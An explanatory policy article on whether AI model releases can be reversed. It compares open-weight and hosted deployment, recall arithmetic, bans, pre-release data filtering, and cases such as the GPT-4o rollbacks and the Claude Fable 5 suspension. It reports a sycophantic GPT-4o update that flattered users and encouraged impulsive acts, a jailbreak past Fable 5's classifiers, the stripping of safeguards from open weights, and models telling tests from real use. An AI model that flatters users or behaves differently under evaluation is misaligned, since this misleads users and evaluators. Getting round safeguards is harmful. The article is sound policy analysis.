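# Irreversibility of AI model deployment and the limits of voluntary restraint after public release

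## What it means to release a model and to take it back

Releasing an AI model means making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own products. The form of release, which can range from a chat window on a website to a complete set of files that anyone may download, determines what the developer can still do afterwards. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a chatbot it runs can switch the chatbot off the same day. If it has already given the files away, it can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it cannot make people switch to the new version. Policy researchers and developers therefore debate how careful a developer should be before a release it cannot take back, and whether one developer's care makes much difference while others build similar systems.

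### Weights and who holds them

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the weights is cheap. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, states in *Kimi K3*, the documentation for its largest model, that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). One copy of the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, consists of 96 files of roughly 17 gigabytes each, or about 1.6 terabytes in total, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

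The developer of a hosted model keeps the model's files. Users send requests through an app or programming interface to servers that the developer or a licensed cloud company controls, and they receive only the outputs. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, whatever the licence says about their use. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 this way on 27 July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

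Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, because any company with servers can run such a model and sell access to it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites this as an advantage of openness, since competition among hosts pushes prices down toward the cost of computing. To the customer, the service looks like any other hosted model, but if one host shuts down, another can continue to offer the model using the same weights.

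Journalists and companies often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper that argues for publishing everything, explains that an organisation with only the weights can train the model further, but cannot rebuild it from a different mixture of data, change the original training objective or try another architecture unless it also has the materials and recipes from earlier in the process.

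### The range of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, instead of a choice between the two. Outsiders cannot access any part of a fully closed system and may not know it exists. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and looks for misuse between them. Hosted access lets people use the model through the developer's own interface. Access through a programming interface lets outside software query the model, and sometimes fine-tune it (train it further on the user's data), while the developer tracks users and limits how much they can request. In a downloadable release, the developer provides the weights but withholds some components, such as the training data, whereas in a fully open release the developer provides everything. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and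 study, but their risks are harder for the developer to control.

The six levels overlap somewhat, because staged release is a timetable that can move a model from one kind of access to another. Solaiman notes that GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in steps in 2019, would now count as downloadable. Gating, the practice of choosing who gets access, can also apply at several levels. Developers usually show a hosted model to a few vetted partners after using it internally and before launching it publicly. They can also gate a download, but less reliably, since recipients may pass the files on.

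A developer's control after release drops steeply at one point on the gradient, which Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places where the weights become public. Until then, the developer can update safety filters, watch for abuse, revoke access or shut the system down. Afterward, it can do none of these things for copies that others hold. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a proprietary model later but cannot close an open-weight one. Meta, for example, kept Muse Spark proprietary at its debut in April 2026 and later offered an open-weight version, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*.

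A model's availability is also a poor guide to whether people can use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) added three aspects of access to the gradient: resourcing (the hardware and money needed to run a model), technical usability (interfaces and the skill they demand) and utility (whether the model works in the user's language, for example). They report that running Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, required at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips at reduced numerical precision, and twelve at the original precision with the longest inputs the model accepts. The chips alone cost about $200,000 to $300,000. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but most of them presumably own nothing more powerful than a laptop.

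A hosted model may reach far more people than an open-weight model that few can afford to run. Its developer can switch it off, but it may still leave behind more changes in people's habits and knowledge. The cost of hardware doesn't permanently limit an open-weight model's reach, because others can compress the model to run on cheaper machines or offer it as a service.

Developers have reasons beyond marketing to publish weights. Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, list outside scrutiny of developers' claims, research that requires direct access to the weights, adaptation to neglected languages, private use on local machines and a wider spread of power over the technology. They cite the *International AI Safety Report* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. The report itself limits this view to models that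 are not capable enough to be dangerous. Much of the disagreement about openness is over which models meet that condition.

### Five questions about reversal

A release can be reversible in one respect and permanent in another. Reversibility involves five separate questions: can the developer end access, can it get copies back, can others forget what they learned, can users do without the model, and can anyone repair the harm already done? The answers depend on how the model was released.

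| | Internal use | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer end access? | Yes | Yes, for some users or for all | No, though removal from popular sites makes copies harder to find |
| Can it get copies back? | Outsiders hold none, barring theft or a leak | Outsiders hold none, barring theft or a leak | No |
| Can others forget what they learned? | No, but few people outside have learned anything | No; withdrawal only stops further learning | No, and they can go on studying the weights |
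| Can users do without the model? | Only the company has to adjust | At a cost that grows with their reliance on it | They do not have to, since their copies keep working |
| Can anyone repair the harm? | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm; the host's records and fixes help | Depends on the harm; the developer has no records of use and cannot impose fixes |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a model's host can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. The host can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded.

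The entries for internal and hosted models assume that the files stay where they are. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but judged that current security may not stop the most capable attackers. Weights can also leak, which moves a model past the break in the gradient without the company deciding to release it. In 2022 Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman they leaked after 12 days.

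Hosting a model offers much weaker protection against competitors learning from it. They can collect its outputs and train their own models on them, a method called distillation. They can also learn from a technical paper which approach worked, and the launch itself shows them that such a model can be built. Still, companies behave as though publishing weights would reveal more than outputs already do. The Manhattan Institute reports that the leading AI laboratories keep even their older models closed, in part because they fear distillation.

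The usual ranking of hosted and open-weight models reverses when the concern is dependence. A firm that has built its business on a hosted model suffers when the developer withdraws it, and Solaiman and colleagues note that models behind a programming interface can change without notice even if they are never withdrawn. A local copy stays the same for as long as its owner runs it. This permanence is the problem for someone worried about misuse, but it may be the main attraction for a hospital with sensitive records. However, *Project Greenhouse* warns that the developer of an open-weight model may stop publishing improved versions or attach stricter terms to them, which would leave an organisation that relied on those versions with a working but ageing model.

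A developer can switch off a hosted model, but that power is less useful when so many customers rely on the model that switching it off would do serious damage. An emergency might justify the damage, but a company with paying customers probably wouldn't think a vague suspicion did.

Whether anyone can repair harm depends mostly on the kind of harm. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can restore a life or make a leaked secret private again. The form of release affects how quickly people notice the harm and stop more of it. A model's host can search its records for the account responsible and send one correction to every user. Tse and colleagues observe that the developer of an open-weight model can neither trace misuse to its source nor make anyone install an update.

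Lasting losses can also come from models whose weights are not published. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to compare release policies and includes a separate, one-time penalty for losses that persist. In the baseline, this penalty is positive for open-weight release, because nobody can recall the copies, and zero for controlled access. But Commey treats that zero as an assumption to vary. An attacker may compromise the provider, a government may capture it, or its service may fail for everyone at once, and some of those losses could last. A joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), makes the related point that a system's risk depends on the model, its use and the surrounding safeguards as well as on whether the weights are open.

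### Forms of voluntary restraint

Voluntary restraint means that a developer holds back, delays or limits a model when no law requires it. People use the phrase for at least four decisions with different consequences.

If a developer decides not to train a model, no weights exist for anyone to steal, leak or publish, and there is no release to reverse. But the developer also learns nothing from the model about its uses or dangers.

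When a company declines to release a finished model, it still has the weights, its staff still know how they made them, and it may use the model for its own work. "Not released" often means "not released to the public". Zhang cites Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from general release over cybersecurity concerns but made available on restricted terms through its Project Glasswing programme.

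Delaying a release is different from never releasing a model, although announcements of the two can sound alike. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a tiered approach to open weights, recommends that developers defer a release that is not yet safe and never release a model that they cannot make safe. A delayed open-weight release still results in copies that nobody can retrieve. The delay gives the developer time, which is valuable only if someone uses it, for instance to repair the software that the model could help attackers break into.

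Finally, a developer can release a model with limits. On a hosted model, these include content filters, caps on use, identity checks and restrictions by age or region, and they work as long as the host enforces them and users don't get around them. On an open-weight model, the limits depend largely on users' cooperation. Skilled users can remove safety training, and Solaiman notes that licence terms are hard to enforce when the developer cannot see how people use the model. According to Tse and colleagues, users can even weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune on harmless data. Commey still expects default safeguards to deter some casual misuse, because many potential misusers won't bother to alter the model.

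All four decisions are easier to undo than an open-weight release. A company that declines to train a model this year can train it next year, and new management or a worried investor can quickly end a delay.

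## Why published weights cannot be recalled

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, through its API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported. During those twelve days, Moonshot could still change the model's filters, block a user or cancel the publication. After that, it had no such power over copies that others had downloaded, and it lost further control as people copied, altered and built on the files.

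### From one file to many copies

A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps most of its control over them until someone downloads a copy, because it manages the page that hosts the files and can delete it or require visitors to register. After a download, the developer can no longer monitor or rate-limit the use of that copy, revoke access to it or impose a fix on it.

Someone who has downloaded the files can upload them to another page or pass them on privately. K3.1 Pro's licence permits this, according to Metro Libre. After that, the developer can't stop new downloads by deleting its own page. People who find the model elsewhere may never see a warning on the original page. According to Tse and colleagues, restrictions on use also don't reliably carry over when people upload modified versions.

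Other people with a copy of the model compress it by storing each weight less precisely. According to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 1.4 at four bits. After compression, the developer can rely less on hardware costs to limit use, and its test results no longer exactly describe the model people run.

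Holders can also train the model further or merge it with others. They can remove its safeguards, which the developer cannot restore, and nobody has to test the altered model before using it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes how the models in use differ more from the one the developer evaluated with each generation of changes. Most users don't need the skill to make such changes themselves because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else to download.

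Finally, companies build the model and its descendants into products, sometimes very quickly. IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026) reports that Huawei supported K3.1 Pro on its Ascend server clusters on the day the weights came out. Its engineers had prepared using what they learned from adapting K3. Once a model is inside other companies' products, a repair has to pass through everyone between the original developer and the final user, and any of them can ignore it. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products share a few base models, one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in all of them at once.

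Developers can try to track this spread by hiding identifying marks in a model's weights, so that investigators can recognise copies of the model and other models derived from it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares the technique to fingerprinting in criminal forensics and notes that people can defeat it with some effort. Even a perfect mark would only show where a model came from, and would give the developer no power over the person running it.

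### Two attempts at removal

In 2023, Meta learned how hard it is to remove leaked weights. It announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February and offered the weights only to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. The weights leaked on 3 March, as Björkegren recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026). Meta at first tried to stop the spread with takedown requests. On 18 July it released the successor, Llama 2, with weights anyone could download. Other developers built many variants of the two models.

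The leak shows that restricting downloads does little to protect a model once enough people have it. It is weaker evidence of what persistent enforcement could achieve, because Meta changed its policy within five months. A company that considered LLaMA dangerous might have tried for longer to have the copies removed and asked governments for help.

In 2024 Runway, a company that makes AI tools for video, deleted its public repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, from Hugging Face. Anyone whose software downloaded the model from Runway's page had to find another address, but copies that other people had uploaded remained available.

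### The arithmetic of deletion

Suppose that a developer discovers a serious danger in a published model and asks everyone who has a copy to delete it. Suppose also that 1,000 people have copies, that they decide independently and that each complies with a probability of 0.99. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

That is roughly one chance in 23,000. On average, ten copies survive.

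If *n* people hold copies and each refuses to delete theirs with a small probability *q*, about *nq* copies survive on average. The chance that none survives is close to e^(−*nq*), so it depends mainly on that average. Raising compliance from 99% to 99.9% in the example lowers the average from ten survivors to one and raises the chance of complete deletion to about 37%. But if 10,000 people hold copies instead of 1,000, the average returns to ten and the chance falls back to about 0.004%. For an even chance of deleting all 1,000 copies, each holder would have to comply with a probability of about 99.93%.

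The starting figures of 1,000 holders and 99% compliance are both optimistic. Meta announced in 2024 that its Llama models had been downloaded nearly 350 million times, according to Björkegren. Automated systems probably fetched the same files many times, so the number of separate holders must be much smaller, but it is unlikely to be as low as 1,000. Compliance is unlikely to reach 99% when some holders want the model for the purpose that alarmed its developer.

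The assumption that deletions are independent is harder to judge. If most copies are on the servers of a few cloud companies, a handful of decisions could remove them together. If complete deletion required ten independent decisions, each with a 99% chance of success, the chance of achieving it would be about 90%. However, a single person who refuses to delete the files can upload them again, and the developer then has to start over.

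A recall can be useful even if some copies survive. In the first example, the request almost certainly fails to eliminate the model, but it removes 99% of the copies on average. This would help a lot if the danger came from many people misusing the model in small ways, but much less if it came from one capable group.

### What still limits the spread

Hardware is the most obvious limit on who can run the largest models. Even at 1.4 terabytes, K3.1 Pro is far too large for a single machine with consumer graphics chips, as IT之家 observes. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the added misuse risk from the largest open models. But someone who cannot afford the chips today can store the files until computing is cheaper or a smaller version appears.

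Most people look for models on a few hosting sites, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope. These sites can take down a dangerous model, check who downloads it and look for altered versions. The UK AI Security Institute says that halting downloads can slow a model's spread. It also suggests that the developer replace the model with a safer one, which would make the dangerous version obsolete sooner.

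Replacing an old model with a better one works best on ordinary users, who switch because they want the most capable model. An attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack. The old model stops being useful to the attacker when defences improve, for example when software makers have fixed the weaknesses it can find, and newer models do not by themselves improve defences.

Licences give developers some influence over large companies. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for its K2 model mostly allowed free use but required products above a certain size to display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). With K3, the company added commercial obligations for firms that sell access to the model, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. For K3.1 Pro, Metro Libre reports that a firm that offers the model as a service and has revenue above $20 million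 a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot. These conditions affect companies with contracts and reputations to protect, but a person who runs the model in secret has little reason to comply with them.

### Could a ban make a dangerous model marginal?

A government could go further than a licence and forbid companies to host a dangerous model or distribute its files. Some people think few would then use the model, even though copies survived. This is plausible, because most users lack the hardware to run a very large model and depend on companies that would have to obey the law. Data centres are also harder to hide than files. A ban on commercial hosting could end most use of a model like K3.1 Pro within the country that imposed it.

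Most people who give up a model under a ban are not the ones the government is worried about. If 100,000 people use a model and 100 of them intend serious harm, a ban might stop 99% of the ordinary users but only half of the dangerous ones, who have stronger reasons to evade it. Total use would fall by about 99%, but 50 dangerous users would remain. These figures are invented, but a ban is likely to stop a smaller share of malicious users whenever they are more determined than the rest.

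How much a ban on a published model would help depends on the kind of harm. A ban could greatly reduce fraud or fake images that casual users produce in large numbers through convenient services. It would offer less protection against a weapon or major cyberattack that a small group could prepare on its own servers. Controlling data centres also becomes less effective as compression and cheaper chips let more people run the same model.

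Timing and borders weaken a ban further. Governments usually want evidence of danger before they act, and a US government report found in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights. By the time such evidence appears, there may be copies of the files in many countries. If one country bans them, foreign hosts can keep distributing the files unless their governments cooperate. China's draft export controls of October 2026, which cover AI tools that generate malware, suggest that some cooperation may be possible. But a group willing to break the law at home will probably not care much about export rules either.

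A ban is still worth considering when the alternative is to leave a dangerous model on every major platform. It would give defenders more time and keep the model away from impulsive or unskilled users. But the belief that governments can contain a model later is a poor reason to publish it.

### Putting protection in before release

Developers cannot add protection to other people's copies, so they have to decide before release how much protection those copies need. Z.AI, for example, gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test both the model as published and what a skilled, well-funded group could get out of the weights after modifying them. They also recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

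Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, so testing before deployment could miss dangerous capabilities. If one is discovered after an open-weight model is released, the developer cannot recall the weights. This makes it attractive to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the filtering of training data on biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text and, for the others, removed documents about topics that can stand in for knowledge of biological weapons.

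The filter had up to two stages. A simple program first searched each document for a list of technical terms, and more than 90% of documents passed without further review. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents for the last phase of training, and those it classified as harmless were readmitted. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

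To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A model can get 46% of these questions right by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not decline.

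The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering withstood this training over 10,000 steps. Protections that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps, so filtering was more than ten times as durable. It also withstood further training on unrelated text, which is reassuring for companies that adapt a model in good faith.

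O'Brien and colleagues also found clear limits to filtering. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that is supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. They reply that a person with such a tool could read the information directly, so the model may add little. That seems right for a simple fact, but less so for material that takes an expert to interpret. A second type of safeguard, added after training, made the models worse at using supplied information, but none of the defences held against a combination of attacks. The researchers also tried teaching models false information about the dangerous topics, which did not clearly help and sometimes made matters worse.

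The results may not carry over to the largest models. K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the study, and a more capable model might work out missing facts from the science it knows. The test also measured only knowledge of facts, which is just part of what someone would need to build a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute still ranks careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the weights as the two most important techniques for open-weight models. Its judgement is informed but not independent, because several of its staff worked on the study.

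### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a practical test

Moonshot has tried something similar on one of the largest open-weight models. It had some reason to, because according to NIST, the US standards agency, the earlier K3's safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting offensive cyber operations when the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined it. K3 was still well behind the best American models, completing an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against their 28.5.

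For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) but kept general programming skills. It said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would push the limits of cyber capability. The Indian Express reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Nobody outside the company had verified the result.

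If the figures are accurate, the filtering doubled the share of problems that the model failed to solve, from 9.5% to 19.0%. In the company's results, as reproduced by IT之家, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, which places it above the published version of K3.1 Pro but below the unrestricted one. The published version can still solve four out of five problems and outperforms K3, so Moonshot has slowed its open models' progress in this area but has not reversed it.

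The effect is much weaker than the near-total lack of knowledge in the biology study, perhaps for two reasons. Finding a flaw in software requires many of the same skills as writing good software, which Moonshot wanted to keep. IT之家 also reports that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch. If the filtering covered only the later training, K3.1 Pro may have kept much of K3's knowledge. Moonshot's comparison does not show how easily someone could restore the missing skills. K3's weights, published in July without this filtering, also remain available.

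### The case for permanence

Permanence protects users against decisions by companies and governments. Someone with a local copy and the hardware to run it can keep using the model if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms, or if a government orders it to stop serving foreign customers. Customers of hosted models have no such assurance, as the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 showed. For a country without a leading AI company, that assurance may matter more than having the best model.

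Permanence also helps research, because scientists can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same weights. If a company retires a hosted model, outsiders can no longer test it.

In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter supporting open weights. Companies that build on open-weight models have a commercial interest in keeping them available, so the letter is better evidence that many firms value openness than that its benefits outweigh its dangers. Still, a restriction would put at risk the businesses that rely on these models.

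A more specific argument for releasing weights is that they help defenders. Hugging Face used an open-weight model after the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. An organisation in that position may have records too confidential to send to another company, and a hosted model's filters may block requests to examine malicious code, even from the victim. With the weights, defenders can inspect the model, adapt it to their own systems and run it during an emergency without waiting for a provider's approval. Moonshot similarly argues that open models could help more organisations inspect and repair old, neglected software.

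But attackers gain the same independence, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that openness reduces risk overall only if defenders adapt faster than capabilities improve and spread to people who would misuse them. A hospital may need months to install a software fix that an attacker can study in an afternoon. However, the attacker may already have a capable model through theft, fraud or a foreign supplier, in which case withholding open models from the hospital only leaves it worse off.

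Filtering that makes a model worse at finding and exploiting flaws makes it less useful to criminals, but also to security teams trying to find the same flaws first. Vetted access to a hosted model could give those teams the full capability without publishing the model, but they would then depend on a company that can withdraw access.

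## What can be withdrawn when the developer hosts the model

A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it, which worries customers who depend on the model but is also the main safety advantage of hosting. How much this helps depends on how soon the developer notices a problem, how precisely it can act and how much its customers will tolerate. OpenAI and Anthropic both withdrew widely used models in 2025 and 2026, with very different results.

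### The controls a host keeps

A request to a hosted model passes through several stages on the host's servers. Software identifies the account and checks which models it may use. It then adds the system prompt, standing instructions that users normally don't see, and sends everything to a running copy of the model. Filters may check the request on the way in and the answer on the way out. Since every user's requests go through these stages, a single change by the host can affect all users at once.

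The host can switch a model off by no longer sending requests to it, and can do this in one product while keeping the model running in another. It can restore an earlier version by redirecting requests to the old weights, but only if it kept them and has servers ready to run them. Rewriting the system prompt is quicker because the weights stay the same, but the model may not follow the new instructions reliably.

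Many filters are classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that sort requests into harmless and potentially harmful ones. They sometimes block harmless requests and let harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Stricter settings catch more dangerous requests but also annoy more legitimate users. The host can pass a blocked request to a weaker model so that the user still gets an answer.

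The host can also limit who uses the model, but to do this it needs to know something about who the users are and what they have been doing. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and says this policy hurts its relations with customers.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and later retrained it several times to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. It released another such update over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with that update.

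OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, rating the model's answers with a score that combines several signals. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model was sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging them to act on impulse.

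OpenAI's tests before the launch had looked good. Users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares reactions to different versions, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, so the test probably favoured the same agreeable answers that the training had rewarded.

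Within days, users were widely reporting that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI watched the complaints and its own data over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because its engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The rollback finished about four days after the rollout had.

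The conditions for a withdrawal were close to ideal. OpenAI could go back to the version people had been using the week before, and few users had had time to become attached to the new one. The flaw was also easy to see in ordinary conversation. If an update had instead made the model slightly worse at spotting drug interactions, or made it write code with hidden weaknesses, people might have used it for months before anyone connected the failures.

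Even four days is a long time for a product with about 500 million weekly users, the figure given in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the chatbot encouraged someone to send a furious letter to an employer on Saturday, the rollback on Tuesday came too late to prevent it. OpenAI did not estimate how many people acted on such advice.

The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. It also said that its tests would never catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. That is a reasonable argument for releasing hosted models before they are perfect, as long as people can recover from the mistakes.

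### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers to block dangerous uses of its hacking capabilities.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about it and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June.

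The next day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lawyers dispute whether export-control law allows this. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By ten that evening the company had taken both models offline for everyone.

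The order did not require a shutdown for American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it could not comply while still serving Americans. A few weeks earlier, the government had asked it to end one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. A host can easily cut off a customer it can name, but it may be unable to exclude a category of people if it never collected the information that defines the category. Collecting passports from every user in advance would create serious privacy risks.

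#### The government's reasons

The government's account comes mostly from unnamed officials and includes more than one reason. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported this claim and a separate motive. A person familiar with the matter said the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

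In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials described the jailbreak as far more serious than Anthropic did. By this account, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. IAPP reports that another official told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of pleading with the company.

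#### Anthropic's reply

People close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the government's first call contained no technical details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that when it gave other models the same tasks, its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code.

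If this is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, because attackers could already do what it allowed. The shutdown took Fable 5 away from its users, but anyone who wanted these abilities could still download Kimi K2.7, which no government can recall.

However, Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and it designed, ran and published the comparison itself. The comparison also covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. A more skilled attacker might have used the same technique to get more out of Fable 5 than out of Kimi K2.7.

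Anthropic's view has some outside support. The security expert Katie Moussouris read the report and told The Atlantic that the behaviour looked like ordinary defensive work, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic and White House Clash Over Fable 5 Restrictions*. More than 100 security executives and experts also asked the administration to ease the restrictions, but they argued that defenders needed the model, which doesn't settle how bad the jailbreak was. Just Security notes that the government does not publish orders of this kind. Nobody has published evidence that the jailbreak opened the model's full abilities, so Anthropic's narrower account is better supported. But Anthropic's tests don't address the suspicion of Chinese access, which would have been a reason to restrict Mythos even if the jailbreak was trivial.

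#### The return of the model

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a set of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. The public had been able to use the model for only three days before the shutdown.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, and those requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. In a statement reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, which suggests that the new classifier mattered to him. Fox Business could not establish what had persuaded officials.

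Anthropic shut the models down in less than five hours, whereas the filter and the negotiations around it took more than two weeks. A host can shut a model down without understanding the problem, but it needs to understand the problem well to build a filter that blocks one dangerous use and allows the rest. It may have to keep the model offline while it develops the filter.

### The removal of GPT-4o

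OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without notice. GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT for about fifteen months. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), only ChatGPT's original model had been the default for as long.

Many users were furious, and some were grieving. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Users protested on social media under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within three days of the removal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back.

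In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) analysed 150 posts in Japanese and English from 8 and 9 August and found that users often described GPT-4o as a trusted partner or even a boyfriend. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 English-language posts on X from 381 accounts and found reactions similar to mourning for a friend, according to The Decoder. Both samples include only people who cared enough to post, so they are good evidence of how strong the attachment could be, but not of how many ChatGPT users felt it.

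People who selected the restored model did not always get replies from it. In late September the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This kind of routing is a partial withdrawal, because users can still select the model but the host decides when it replies.

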